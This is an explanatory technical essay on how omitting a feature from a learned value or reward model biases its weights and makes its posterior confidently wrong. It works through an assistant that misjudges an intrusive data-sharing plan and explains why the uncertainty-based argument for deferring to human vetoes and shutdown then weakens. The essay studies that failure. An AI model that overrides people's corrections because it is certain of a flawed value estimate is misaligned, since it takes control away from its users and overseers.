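# Omitted-variable bias in learned models of human preferences and its effect on deference

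## What a learned value model is, and what it means for it to defer

A value model is a function, learned from data, that gives each possible outcome a number for how much people would want it. Engineers use one when they can't write down what people want but can observe what people choose. The best-known kind is the reward model, which scores a language model's answers so that training can push the language model towards high-scoring ones. Robots and software assistants use other kinds to pick routes, movements and plans.

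A value model can only give weight to the features it includes. If people also care about something the model leaves out, and that thing tends to rise or fall with an included feature, the fitted weight on the included feature will wrongly reflect the influence of both. Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias. It also matters in systems that people expect to be able to correct, because a system that uses its value model to choose a plan may use the same model to decide whether a person's objection should stop it.

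### From choices to weights

Suppose an assistant arranges things for its user and must often choose between two plans that differ in how much time they save, how much money they cost and how much of the user's personal data they disclose. Each of these is a feature, a measurable aspect of an outcome that a value model can weight. The simplest value model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results, and much of the theory of deference uses this form. In this example, the user's true weights are +1 for a unit of time saved, -1 for a unit of money spent and -3 for a unit of data disclosed. The assistant starts without these weights and has to infer them from what the user does.

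People do not always pick the better option, so the recovery needs a theory of their mistakes. The usual one is the Boltzmann rule, under which the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its value. With two options it becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a statistics paper of 1952:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{V(A)/\beta}}{e^{V(A)/\beta} + e^{V(B)/\beta}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V(A)-V(B))/\beta}}$$

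Here V is the value of a plan and β, the human noise level, is how error-prone the system takes the person to be. When β is near 0, the person almost always picks the better plan, and as β grows, the choice approaches a coin toss. (Some papers define β inversely, so that a high value means few errors.) Suppose plan A saves two units more time than plan B, costs one unit more and discloses the same amount of data. A is worth 2 - 1 = 1 more than B, and with β = 1 the user picks it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 73%. If A also discloses one more unit of data than B, the difference in value drops to -2 and the probability to 12%.

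In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) derive the Bradley–Terry formula from a model in which a person perceives each option's value plus a random error and chooses the option with the larger total. If the errors are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with one long tail, Bradley–Terry follows exactly. Researchers first used models of this family to study judgements about sensory stimuli and choices between ways of travelling across a city. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the two-option case is the binary logit familiar to economists.

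Fitting starts from the recorded choices and searches for the weights that make them most probable. A reward model for a language model is fitted to recorded choices in the same way, but it replaces the weighted sum with a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. The network isn't given a list of features, so the weighted sum is a simplified picture of it, but a useful one because its errors are simple enough to work out by hand. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also treats a good reward score as approximately a weighted sum of underlying dimensions.

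Even when the model is right, choices don't determine the zero point or the scale of its values. Adding the same constant to every plan's value changes no choice probability, so only differences in value can show up in the data. Doubling every weight along with the noise level also changes no probability. We can therefore infer from a user's choices that disclosure counts three times as much as money, but the number in "+1 for a unit of time" is partly a convention about units.

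Omission also gets in because a recorded choice shows which option won but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* argues that this is a problem with Bradley–Terry training in general, because the label does not identify the dimensions that decided it and the model has to infer the reasons from statistical patterns across similar examples. If the real reason is missing from the model, the model will still infer another one from those patterns.

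### Ratings and orders

People can also give graded feedback. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models from human feedback, Lambert distinguishes ratings, which score one answer in isolation, from rankings, which compare two. Rankings often use a graded scale to record how much better one answer is; early versions of Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale. Lambert says that in practice almost everyone discards the grades and trains only on which answer won. The grades are useful for theoretical analysis, though, because if the user states how much better plan A is than plan B, and the statement equals the true difference plus random noise, then learning the weights is ordinary linear regression.

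A robot can also learn what a person wants from the orders they give. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), a person orders a robot to take an action at every step. The robot treats the order as a Boltzmann choice among all available actions and updates its estimate of the weights before deciding what to do. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend this idea to other kinds of behavior. Pushing a robot's arm aside counts as a choice among all the pushes the person could have given, and pressing the off switch counts as choosing "what the robot did so far, then nothing" over "what the robot was about to do". They concede that this is risky when nobody observes the set of alternatives, because a wrong guess about what else the person could have done leads to a wrong inference about what the person wants.

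A veto therefore does two jobs. It is an instruction, and it is also one more data point for the value model.

### Prior, posterior and the hypotheses in between

So far the fit has produced a single best set of weights. A system that must represent its own uncertainty needs a probability for each hypothesis about what the person wants, and it can get these by Bayesian updating. It starts with a set of probabilities called the prior. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by how likely the observation would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. The updated probabilities are called the posterior.

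Suppose the assistant considers only two hypotheses about the weight on time, 0 and 1, and gives each a probability of one half. It watches the user choose between two plans that are identical except that one saves one more unit of time. The user picks the faster plan with probability 0.73 if the weight is 1 and 0.5 if it is 0, so after seeing the user pick it once, the assistant's posterior on 1 rises to 0.73/(0.73 + 0.5), or 59%. If the user picks the faster plan in 73 of 100 choices, the odds in favour of 1 are about 59,000 to one.

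The weights 0 and 1 were the assistant's whole hypothesis space, the set of all value functions it treats as possible. If the true weight is 3, the user takes the faster plan in about 95 of a hundred choices, and the odds for 1 over 0 come out near 200 trillion to one. The assistant reaches this wrong answer without any arithmetic error, because posterior probabilities must add up to one across the hypothesis space and so compare hypotheses only with each other, not with anything outside the set.

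A model is misspecified when its hypothesis space, or its assumption about how people behave, does not include the truth. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who keeps pushing a robot arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table, but distance to the table is not among the things the robot can value. Bobu and colleagues argue that even methods that carefully track uncertainty fail here, because they compare the hypotheses with each other without checking whether any of them is right.

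Widening the family of functions does not by itself correct for an omitted variable. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a machine that learns how much butter a cook likes in a risotto, using a hypothesis space that contains smooth curves of nearly any shape. After thirty comparisons, the average curve ranks the recipes as the cook does. Leaving out the other ingredients does no harm here because they are held fixed. If the salt had changed along with the butter, no curve over butter, however flexible, could have represented a taste for salt.

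### Three kinds of ignorance

An assistant can fail to know what its user wants in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

The mildest case is an unknown weight on a known feature. Early on, the assistant may not know how much its user minds spending money, so its posterior on that weight is wide. More ratings of the usual sort will narrow the posterior. Until they do, its width correctly indicates that asking the user would be worthwhile.

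If a feature never varies in the data, the data cannot show how much a person cares about it. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with two paths through a small grid, both of which end at the goal. A person's preference between them may show a dislike of walking on the rug, but it cannot show whether reaching the goal matters. The posterior on that weight stays as wide as the prior. More data of the same kind will not narrow it, but data in which the feature varies would. A system that can represent the feature can still act sensibly by taking this uncertainty into account. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), a designer tunes a robot's reward in a world of grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava. A robot that treats the designer's reward as evidence, valid for the world the designer had in mind, has no reason to trust the weight that reward implies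 for lava, so it goes around. In a harder version, the designer builds no lava detector, but the robot still avoids lava because lava looks different in its raw sensor readings, which shows that a model can sometimes represent a feature the designer forgot.

Real data mostly show a weaker version of this, in which two features both vary but usually vary together. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) trained reward models on answers whose truthfulness and instruction-following were correlated at levels from 0 to 0.9. As the correlation rose, accuracy fell only slightly on new answers from the same source, from 69.3% to 67.6%, but fell from 64.5% to 57.8% on answers where the two qualities conflicted. They attribute this to a shortage of informative examples, which enough data could in principle fix.

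No amount of data can make up for a feature that the model cannot represent. The feature has no weight, so there is no posterior over that weight whose width could signal uncertainty. When the user vetoes a plan because of what it discloses, the model can only fit the veto as an effect of time or money, or as a user error. A large network that takes in raw text reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the description of a plan does not mention who will receive the data, no function of the description can take account of it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar say that leaving out any factor behind people's preferences will necessarily cause omitted-variable bias. That is a little too strong for a weighted sum fitted to ratings, where bias also requires the omitted feature to correlate with an included one, but such correlations are common.

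### Deference and the case for uncertainty

A system defers when it lets a human's order, veto or shutdown decision settle what it does. Observers can tell whether it defers only when the human's decision conflicts with the system's own estimate of what it should do. An assistant that carries out orders only when they match its estimate will look obedient until its user gives one that doesn't.

A system whose job is to get good outcomes can have a reason to defer to its user. Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, starts from three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Suppose such a machine favours a plan but gives some probability to the plan being bad. The user knows things about their own preferences that the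 machine does not, so a veto is evidence that the plan is bad. If the machine acts without asking, it doesn't get that evidence. It therefore serves its objective better by leaving the veto in place.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) formalized this in *The Off-Switch Game* and found that the incentive to defer depends on the machine's uncertainty about the person's preferences and on the person being reasonably good at acting on them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) restates these as requirements that the machine's uncertainty be calibrated and that it treat human interventions as sufficiently rational signals. If either condition weakens, so does deference. Russell adds that uncertainty matters only if further evidence can arrive. A machine that could never learn more would lose nothing by acting on its average guess.

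*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) extends the same framework from off switches to conversational assistants that must decide when a clarifying question is worth asking.

If a system that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them correct it, then giving it a broader set of hypotheses about what they might want should make it more cautious. Milli and colleagues recommend something close to this, after simulations in which extra features made a robot more obedient.

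The weak point in all of these arguments is that "unsure" means spread in the posterior, which covers only the hypothesis space. Russell includes this caveat in his own list of results, where he states that an assisting robot has non-negative value to people under certain assumptions about the "support" of its prior, meaning which hypotheses receive any probability at all. Omitting a feature breaks that sort of assumption. Adding the feature might restore it, but a broad set of hypotheses before the data arrive does not guarantee a broad posterior afterwards, and whether the system defers depends on the posterior.

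### The running example

We can calculate answers to these questions for the assistant. Its value model includes time saved and monetary cost but omits personal data disclosed.

Each training example is a pair of plans with the user's rating of how much better one is than the other. Every feature is a difference between the two plans. Each difference has variance 1, and its mean is zero because the order of the plans is arbitrary. Cost is uncorrelated with the other two features, but time and disclosure are correlated, so a plan that saves one unit more time discloses, on average, half a unit less data. The quick plans in training may have reused companies the user already dealt with, for example, while the slow ones meant filling in forms for new companies. The noise in the ratings has variance 1.

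After training, a plan comes up that saves time in a different way, by handing over a lot of personal data. The plan scores as follows against the alternative.

| Feature | True weight | In the model? | Plan to be judged | Contribution to true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved | +1 | yes | 2 | +2 |
| Money cost | -1 | yes | 1 | -1 |
| Personal data disclosed | -3 | no | 3 | -9 |

The true value is -8, and a user who understood the plan would almost certainly veto it. Under the training pattern, a plan that saved two extra units of time would have disclosed one unit less than the alternative, but this plan discloses three units more. The assistant sees only a saving of 2 and a cost of 1, so even with exactly the right weights on those two features, it would score the plan at +1.

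## Working out what a missing feature does to the learned weights

We calculated the score of +1 by assuming that the assistant had learned the right weights for time and cost, but it won't have learned them. In the training plans, saving time usually went with disclosing less data, and the user rated the quick plans highly partly because they disclosed less. The assistant has no record of disclosure, so it attributes the whole effect to time. We need only two numbers to calculate how much extra weight it gives to time.

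### The formula for ratings

Start with one included feature, x, and one omitted feature, z. Both are differences between two plans, and both average zero. The user's rating is

$$y = w_x x + w_z z + \varepsilon$$

where the w's are the true weights and ε is noise unrelated to either feature. The value model leaves out z and fits y = bx by least squares, which means choosing the b that makes the squared prediction errors as small as possible. With one feature, that b is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. Williams (2015), in *Specification Error*, a set of teaching notes, gets the rest by replacing y with the terms that produced it:

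$$b = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,\; w_x x + w_z z + \varepsilon)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)} = w_x + w_z\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,z)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,\varepsilon)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

The last term is zero because the noise is unrelated to x. The fraction in the middle term is the slope of z on x, or how much the omitted feature changes, on average, when the included one rises by one unit. Writing δ for that slope gives

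$$b = w_x + w_z\,\delta$$

The learned weight is the true weight plus the omitted feature's weight times the slope.

Williams checks this on a constructed dataset of 500 observations. The true weights are 3 and 2, and the slope of the second variable on the first is 0.5. With both variables in the regression, the first gets a weight of 3. With the second left out, it gets 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4, with a standard error of only 0.14. More data would not bring the estimate back to 3, because the gap is not sampling error. The shorter regression estimates the first variable's weight plus the part of the second variable's effect that moves with the first, and that sum is 4. For a different kind of mismatch, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) similarly find in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* that part of the reward error vanishes as comparisons accumulate and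 part remains.

In the assistant's training data δ is -0.5, and the true weight on disclosure is -3, so the learned weight on time is

$$1 + (-3)(-0.5) = 2.5$$

Cost is uncorrelated with the other two features, so its weight stays at -1. The plan to be judged now scores 2.5 × 2 - 1 = +4, but its true value is -8. Of the 12 points of error, 9 come from leaving disclosure out of the sum and 3 from the inflated weight on time.

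There is a second way to reach 2.5 that will be useful for choice data. Split disclosure into the part that time predicts and a remainder r, so that disclosure = -0.5 × time + r. Put this into the user's true values:

$$\text{time} - \text{cost} - 3(-0.5\,\text{time} + r) = 2.5\,\text{time} - \text{cost} - 3r$$

The remainder is uncorrelated with time and cost, so a fit that omits disclosure recovers weights of 2.5 and -1 and treats -3r as noise. For the plan being judged, time predicts a disclosure of -1 but the actual figure is 3, so r is 4 and the hidden term is -12. The remainder has a variance of 0.75 in training (the full variance of 1, less the 0.25 that time accounts for), so a value of 4 is more than four and a half standard deviations from its average. This plan is very unlike the training plans, but only in a feature that the assistant does not record.

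### The direction and size of the error

The bias is the product of two factors, so it is zero if either factor is zero. The textbook chapter *Omitted Variable Bias* therefore says that bias occurs only if the omitted variable affects the outcome and correlates with an included variable. The sign of the bias is the product of the two factors' signs (*Quantitative Methods in Finance*, 2026).

| | Omitted feature rises with the included one | Omitted feature falls as the included one rises |
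|---|---|---|
| People want the omitted feature | Learned weight too high | Learned weight too low |
| People want to avoid it | Learned weight too low | Learned weight too high (the running example) |

"Too high" means shifted upwards, not larger in magnitude. If the included feature has a negative weight, an upward shift makes the model underestimate how much people dislike that feature.

The shift can reverse a weight's sign. Suppose the quick plans in training were quick because they shared the user's details freely, with each unit of time saved bringing an extra half unit of disclosure. The weight on time would then be 1 + (-3)(0.5) = -0.5, and the assistant would behave as if its user disliked saving time. It would score the plan in question at -2 and reject it, which happens to be right. But it would also reject a plan that saved two units of time with no extra disclosure. In this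 example, the sign reverses when the slope exceeds one third.

Reward models for language models can show reversed signs too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured how surface features of answers, such as verbosity, relate to preferences when an experimenter changes only that feature. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the trained models' preferences and at -0.12 with people's. The paper traces this to the training data, where the features are unevenly distributed between the answers people chose and the ones they rejected. An omitted variable would produce that pattern if the chosen answers were better in some way the model couldn't represent and were also longer. But a model that could represent the real reason might still rely on length because length is easier to learn, and we can't tell which happened from the correlations alone.

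A feature that nobody cares about can also pick up weight. If its true weight is 0, the formula still gives it the omitted feature's weight times the slope. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports an apparent example in a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. The experimenters hid the number of food particles from the reward model, which then put extra weight on one joint angle and two components of the robot's action, none of which has any bearing on the true reward. The model also put a large weight on the distance between spoon and mouth, which does matter, but this is weaker evidence because a model with access to every feature weighted distance in a similar way. The resulting robot brought the spoon close to the mouth without making sure that the food stayed on it.

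With several included features, the slope in the formula comes from a regression of the omitted feature on all of them together. Suppose that in the assistant's training data quick plans also tended to be expensive, with a correlation of 0.5 between time and cost, while cost and disclosure remained uncorrelated. A regression of disclosure on both features gives slopes of -0.67 for time and +0.33 for cost. The learned weight on time becomes 3, and the weight on cost becomes -1 + (-3)(0.33) = -2, twice its true size, although cost has no correlation with disclosure. The second condition is therefore that an included feature helps to predict the omitted one once the other included features are known. Checking simple correlations one pair at a time would miss the bias in the cost weight.

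Leaving out a feature often does little damage to the learned weights. Williams's notes include a regression of income on education and job experience for 20 people, where education and experience are slightly negatively correlated. Leaving out experience lowers the coefficient on education from 1.93 to 1.85, about 4%. Leaving out education lowers the coefficient on experience from 0.65 to 0.48, about 26%. The correlation is the same in both cases, but education has the larger coefficient, so omitting it does more harm. A value model's most worrying omissions are therefore things that people care about a great deal and that are correlated with something in the model.

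### Why choices behave differently from ratings

Unlike ratings, choices don't determine the scale of the weights, so choice models set it by fixing the size of the noise. The probit model assumes that the noise in the user's judgement follows a normal distribution with variance 1. The logit model, which is Bradley–Terry when there are two options, assumes a logistic distribution, whose variance is about 3.29 when the human noise level is 1. This is harmless if the model is complete, but Mood warns sociologists in *Logistic Regression* that omitted variables change the estimates even when they are unrelated to the included ones.

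To see why, suppose disclosure is uncorrelated with time and cost. A user who follows the probit model compares two plans that are the same except that one saves an extra unit of time, and picks the faster one in 84% of such comparisons. Now let disclosure vary from pair to pair without being recorded. Sometimes the faster plan is also more intrusive and the user turns it down, and sometimes the slower plan is so intrusive that the user would take almost any alternative. Overall, the user now picks the faster plan in only 62% of comparisons. The user is no more careless than before, but the model's noise is fixed, so it matches the 62% by lowering the weight on time from 1 to 0.32. The weight on cost shrinks by the same factor.

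Yatchew and Griliches (1985), in *Specification Error in Probit Models*, first made this argument, and Cramer (2006), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, retraces it. When z is uncorrelated with x, leaving it out moves the whole of its contribution into the noise. If the noise had variance σ² before, it now has variance σ² plus the omitted feature's squared weight times its variance. The choice model still assumes σ², and to make the two agree it multiplies every remaining weight by

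$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + w_z^2\,\mathrm{Var}(z)/\sigma^2}}$$

This is always less than 1. An uncorrelated omission therefore pulls every weight towards zero, whatever the sign of the omitted feature's own weight.

In the running example, disclosure does correlate with time, so the two effects combine. Take the user's true values, already rewritten as 2.5 time - cost - 3r, and add the user's own noise, with variance 1. If the features follow a joint normal distribution, r is independent of time and cost, and -3r plus the noise is itself normal. Its variance is 1 + 9 × 0.75 = 7.75. The probit model needs a variance of 1, so it divides everything by the square root of 7.75, or 2.78:

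$$\frac{2.5}{2.78} \approx 0.90 \qquad\qquad \frac{-1}{2.78} \approx -0.36$$

The figure is 0.75 rather than 1 because only the part of disclosure that time does not predict acts as noise. *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014) finds the same dependence for probit models with normal covariates, where the correction involves only the omitted variables' coefficients and their variance given the included variables. In logit models the correction also depends on where the variables are centred. In randomized trials, assigning treatment by chance removes its correlation with omitted variables, but the shrinkage remains.

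Logit has no equally neat derivation, because adding a normal variable to logistic noise does not give logistic noise. Cramer used simulation to test how much this matters. He generated samples of 3,000 choices from two independent variables and a logistic noise term, all with equal variance, then refitted the model without the second variable. The formula predicts that the first coefficient should shrink to about 0.70 of its true value. The average over 100 repetitions was 0.66, and Cramer attributes the small extra drop to the noise no longer being logistic. Changing the distribution of the missing variable made little difference for four other shapes, with averages between 0.68 and 0.70, but a variable with two equally likely values lowered the coefficient to 0.61. The two-valued case is relevant to preference learning because many plausible omissions there are yes-or-no features, such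 as whether a plan shares data with a third party.

If the user's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with a noise level of 1, the learned weights are approximately 1.43 for time and -0.57 for cost. They are larger in magnitude than the probit weights because logistic noise is larger than probit noise, so the hidden disclosure term adds proportionally less to it. Time still has 2.5 times the weight of cost.

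### Errors of scale and errors of ratio

The missing feature has caused two kinds of error in the learned weights. A scale error multiplies all the weights by the same positive number, while a ratio error changes the weights relative to one another. The table shows each error separately and both together. Its last column gives the score of the plan to be judged.

| What the assistant learns from | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Money it would spend to save a unit of time | Score of the plan |
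|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's true values, with disclosure at -3 | 1 | -1 | 1 | -8 |
| Ratings, disclosure omitted and uncorrelated | 1 | -1 | 1 | +1 |
| Ratings, disclosure omitted, slope -0.5 | 2.5 | -1 | 2.5 | +4 |
| Choices (probit), disclosure omitted and uncorrelated | 0.32 | -0.32 | 1 | +0.32 |
| Choices (probit), disclosure omitted, slope -0.5 | 0.90 | -0.36 | 2.5 | +1.44 |

An error of scale doesn't change any ranking. If one plan scores higher than another under weights of 1 and -1, it also scores higher under 0.32 and -0.32. Cramer makes the same point about marketing and finance, where a shrunken model still identifies the same likely customers. An error of ratio can change rankings. For example, a plan that saves one unit of time for two units of money and discloses nothing extra is worth 1 - 2 = -1 to the user. The assistant would accept it under either set of weights with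 a ratio of 2.5 and refuse it under either set with a ratio of 1.

In the bottom row, disclosure contaminated only the weight on time, yet the weight on cost looks more biased. The weight on time is 0.90, close to the true +1, because it went up by a factor of 2.5 and then down by a factor of 2.78, and the two errors nearly cancelled. The weight on cost is only about a third of what it should be. Individual weights learned from choice data are therefore poor evidence of bias, and it is better to compare ratios, such as how much money the model would trade for an hour.

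For the same reason, weights from two choice models are hard to compare. Mood warns against comparing logit coefficients across groups, samples, time points or models with different variables, because the coefficients also reflect how much variation each model leaves unexplained. Odds ratios are a standard way to report logit results, but *Log Odds and Ends* says that no single correct one exists. If the assistant's weights for one user are half as large as those for another, the first user may care less about time and money, or more about things the assistant does not record.

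A system can also interpret the shrinkage as extra noise in the user's choices. A person with weights of 2.5 and -1 and a noise standard deviation of 2.78 would make the same choices, on average, as a person with weights of 0.90 and -0.36 and a standard deviation of 1. A system that fixes the size of the weights and estimates the noise instead would conclude that its user is almost three times as error-prone as they are. The scale of the weights does not affect which plan ranks first, but it matters when a system compares its scores with something outside the model, such as a fixed penalty for interrupting the user, or decides how far to trust the user's judgement.

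All the weights shrink by the same factor only if the hidden variation is equally large everywhere. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) lets the noise differ from prompt to prompt in language models. The data then determine only the reward gap divided by that prompt's noise. Two answers to the same prompt keep their order, but a learned gap of 2 on one prompt need not mean a stronger preference than a gap of 1 on another.

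Differences between people are harder to correct for. If users disagree about the value of time, the unexplained variation is larger for pairs of plans that differ more in time. A two-unit difference adds four times as much variance as a one-unit difference. The shrinkage then depends on the features, so no single factor can undo it. According to *The Sign Estimator* (2025), the standard way of fitting reward models does not in general recover people's average values when their preferences differ, and it remains biased even if individual values are spread symmetrically around the average. When a model is fitted to many people's choices, it would therefore be unsafe to assume that omitting a feature leaves the ratios between the learned weights unchanged, even if that feature is uncorrelated with the included ones.

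### When the biased model predicts well

A model with these biased weights can still predict well. Least squares finds the weights that predict best from the available features, and Cunningham presents omitted-variable bias in these terms in lecture slides on regression, with the remaining coefficients absorbing the missing variable's effect. If disclosure usually falls as time saved rises, then time saved helps predict disclosure, and a model that ignored this relationship would predict worse.

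The table compares the assistant's learned weights on time and cost, 2.5 and -1, with the correct ones, 1 and -1. Both sets omit disclosure. For each set, the table gives the average squared error in predicting the user's ratings and how often the score has the same sign as the plan's true value. We assume the features are normally distributed, and only the relation between time and disclosure changes from row to row.

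| Slope of disclosure on time in the new plans | Error, learned weights | Error, correct weights | Error, always predicting 0 | Right verdicts, learned weights | Right verdicts, correct weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.5 (as in training) | 7.75 | 10 | 15 | 76% | 73% |
| 0 | 12.25 | 10 | 12 | 63% | 64% |
| +0.5 | 16.75 | 10 | 9 | 49% | 54% |

On plans like those in training, the biased weights beat the correct ones on both measures. A developer who tested the assistant on held-out examples from the same source would prefer the biased model, which does predict those examples better. When the correlation disappears, the biased weights do slightly worse than predicting zero for everything, and when it reverses, their verdicts are about as good as a coin toss. The correct weights don't do well in that last row either, because they avoid the extra error from the bias but still omit what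 the user cares about most.

Predictions from choice data also remain accurate on average when a feature is missing. Cramer's curtailed logit model had smaller coefficients than the full model but gave almost exactly the same average effect on the probability of a choice (0.129). Its individual predictions were closer to 50%, where the probability curve is steeper, and this offset the smaller coefficients. In the running example, the probit model gives the intrusive plan a score of 1.44, which corresponds to a 92% chance that the user will accept it. That figure is correct across training pairs with the same differences in time and cost, but the user's real chance of accepting this plan is practically zero.

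Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the missing factor may be a trait of the person giving the feedback. For example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and like detailed answers. A model with no record of who is an expert can learn to predict that everyone who asks about such a topic wants jargon. The researchers built datasets in which labellers judged answers for either helpfulness or harmlessness, and varied how closely that objective matched the type of prompt. When the match was perfect, three different reward models did well on familiar combinations of prompt type and objective but scored just under 55% on unfamiliar ones. Nothing was missing from the models' inputs, which included each labeller's objective, but the training data had no cases in which the objective didn't match the prompt type. Accuracy on the unfamiliar combinations rose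 as the match loosened.

### Which weight on time is the true one

One can object to calling 2.5 an error at all. *Removing Specification Errors from the Usual Formulation of Binary Choice Models* (2016) takes up an argument by the statisticians Pratt and Schlaifer that omitted variables are not unique. Different lists of variables can produce the same outcomes, and whether the included variables correlate with the error term can depend on which list is chosen. The paper therefore rejects the usual assumption, which it finds in Cramer and in Yatchew and Griliches, that the error term is unrelated to the included variables.

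The running example has this ambiguity. We described the user's values as time - cost - 3 × disclosure. We could also have described them as 2.5 time - cost - 3r, where r is disclosure beyond the amount predicted from the time saved. Both formulas give every plan the same value. Because r is uncorrelated with time, if r is the omitted feature, the true weight on time is 2.5 and the ratings produce no bias.

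The weight of 1 is the value of an extra unit of time if disclosure stays the same, and 2.5 is its value if disclosure changes along with time as it did in training. For predicting more ratings from the same source, 2.5 is the right weight. But an assistant that arranges new plans can save time by methods that were not in the training data, and the old relation between time and disclosure may not hold for them. The user's dislike of disclosure carries over to those plans, whereas r has to be redefined whenever the relation changes. That is a good reason to treat +1 as the true weight here, but it depends on knowing that disclosure was the thing to hold fixed, which nobody could discover from the assistant's data alone.

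## Working out when the system becomes certain of the wrong answer

As ratings accumulate, the assistant's learned weight on time settles at 2.5, and its posterior narrows around that value. The updating works as designed, because 2.5 predicts the ratings better than any other weight that the assistant can consider.

### Where the posterior goes when every hypothesis is false

For any two hypotheses, h and k, we can write Bayesian updating as a running sum of log odds, in which p_h(y) is the probability that h gave to an observation y:

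$$\log \text{odds}_n = \log \text{prior odds} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p_h(y_i)}{p_k(y_i)}$$

The prior contributes a fixed amount, while the sum keeps growing. By the law of large numbers, the average term in the sum approaches its expected value under the process that really produces the data, p*. That expected value is the difference between two divergences, KL(p*, k) - KL(p*, h), where

$$KL(p^*, h) = E_{p^*}\left[\log \frac{p^*(y)}{p_h(y)}\right]$$

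Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how far, on average and on a log scale, the hypothesis's probabilities fall short of the true ones. As the lecture notes *Model Selection* (2019) point out, it is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions match. The odds favoring the hypothesis with the smaller divergence over its rival grow exponentially with more data, even if that divergence is far from zero.

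This explains the earlier odds of 200 trillion to one for a weight of 1 over a weight of 0, when the true weight was 3. The user took the faster plan 95% of the time. The predicted rate was 73% under a weight of 1, a divergence of 0.16, and 50% under a weight of 0, a divergence of 0.49. The log odds in favour of 1 grow by the difference, 0.33, with each choice. After a hundred choices they reach 33, and e³³ is about 200 trillion.

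*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that the posterior of a wrong model ends up inside a limited set of hypotheses, which may contain more than one. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gave conditions under which it collapses to a single point. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) showed that the maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes the data most probable, also converges to a well-defined limit when the model is wrong, though that limit may not be the quantity the researcher wanted.

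Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, showed that the posterior of a smooth, misspecified model with finitely many weights approaches a normal curve centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate. Its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. A correct model's posterior narrows at the same rate, so narrowing is not evidence that a posterior is closing in on the truth.

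### Ten, a hundred and ten thousand ratings

The ratings vary around the assistant's predictions with the variance of 7.75 found earlier, of which 6.75 comes from disclosure. The standard error of the weight on time is therefore √(7.75/n). The table assumes a flat prior and an estimate that equals its expected value. Its last column gives the probability the assistant assigns to the intrusive plan being worse than the alternative.

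| Ratings | Standard error | 95% interval for the weight on time | Distance from +1, in standard errors | Typical odds for 2.5 over 1 | Probability that the plan is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.8 to 4.2 | 1.7 | 4 to 1 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.28 | 1.95 to 3.05 | 5.4 | 2 million to 1 | under 1 in 10 billion |
| 10,000 | 0.028 | 2.45 to 2.55 | 54 | 10⁶³⁰ to 1 | practically zero |

The prediction errors worked out earlier are 7.75 for the learned weights and 10 for the correct ones. Each rating therefore adds (10 - 7.75)/(2 × 7.75), or about 0.145, to the log odds in favor of the learned weights.

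The user's true value for the plan is -8 regardless of the number of ratings. With ten ratings, the assistant is wrong but not yet sure: its 95% interval would contain the true weight in about 60% of repeated samples. With a hundred ratings, the interval would contain it in about 0.03% of samples.

If the assistant had recorded disclosure, 10,000 ratings would have given it a weight on time of +1 with a standard error of 0.012. A developer who saw only "2.5, standard error 0.028" and "1.0, standard error 0.012" would have no reason to suspect the first. Further checks against the training data might not help. If the features are normally distributed and the assistant estimates the noise variance as well as the weights, its predictions match the true distribution of ratings for any given time and cost. The divergence is then exactly zero, even though the model is wrong about what the user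 values.

The 95% interval for a single rating still extends about 5.5 either side of the prediction, however many ratings the assistant has seen. The assistant treats this spread as noise in the user's judgement, so the spread does not affect its estimate of a plan's value. If it instead treated the 6.75 as value it could not observe, it would give the intrusive plan about a 6% chance of being worse than the alternative, and more ratings of the same kind would not reduce that chance.

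Choices lead to the same false certainty, but it is harder to spot. Under the probit model, the posterior concentrates on weights of 0.90 for time and -0.36 for cost. An interval for the weight on time might contain +1 for quite a while, even as the posterior becomes certain that the user would pay 2.5 units of money to save a unit of time.

### Correcting the width of the interval

If a model is correct and the data are ample, a 95% posterior interval contains the true value in about 95% of repeated datasets. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that this can fail when the model is misspecified. As data accumulate, the interval narrows around the best-fitting value, which may not be the true one. The interval can also be too narrow or too wide to have 95% coverage of the best-fitting value.

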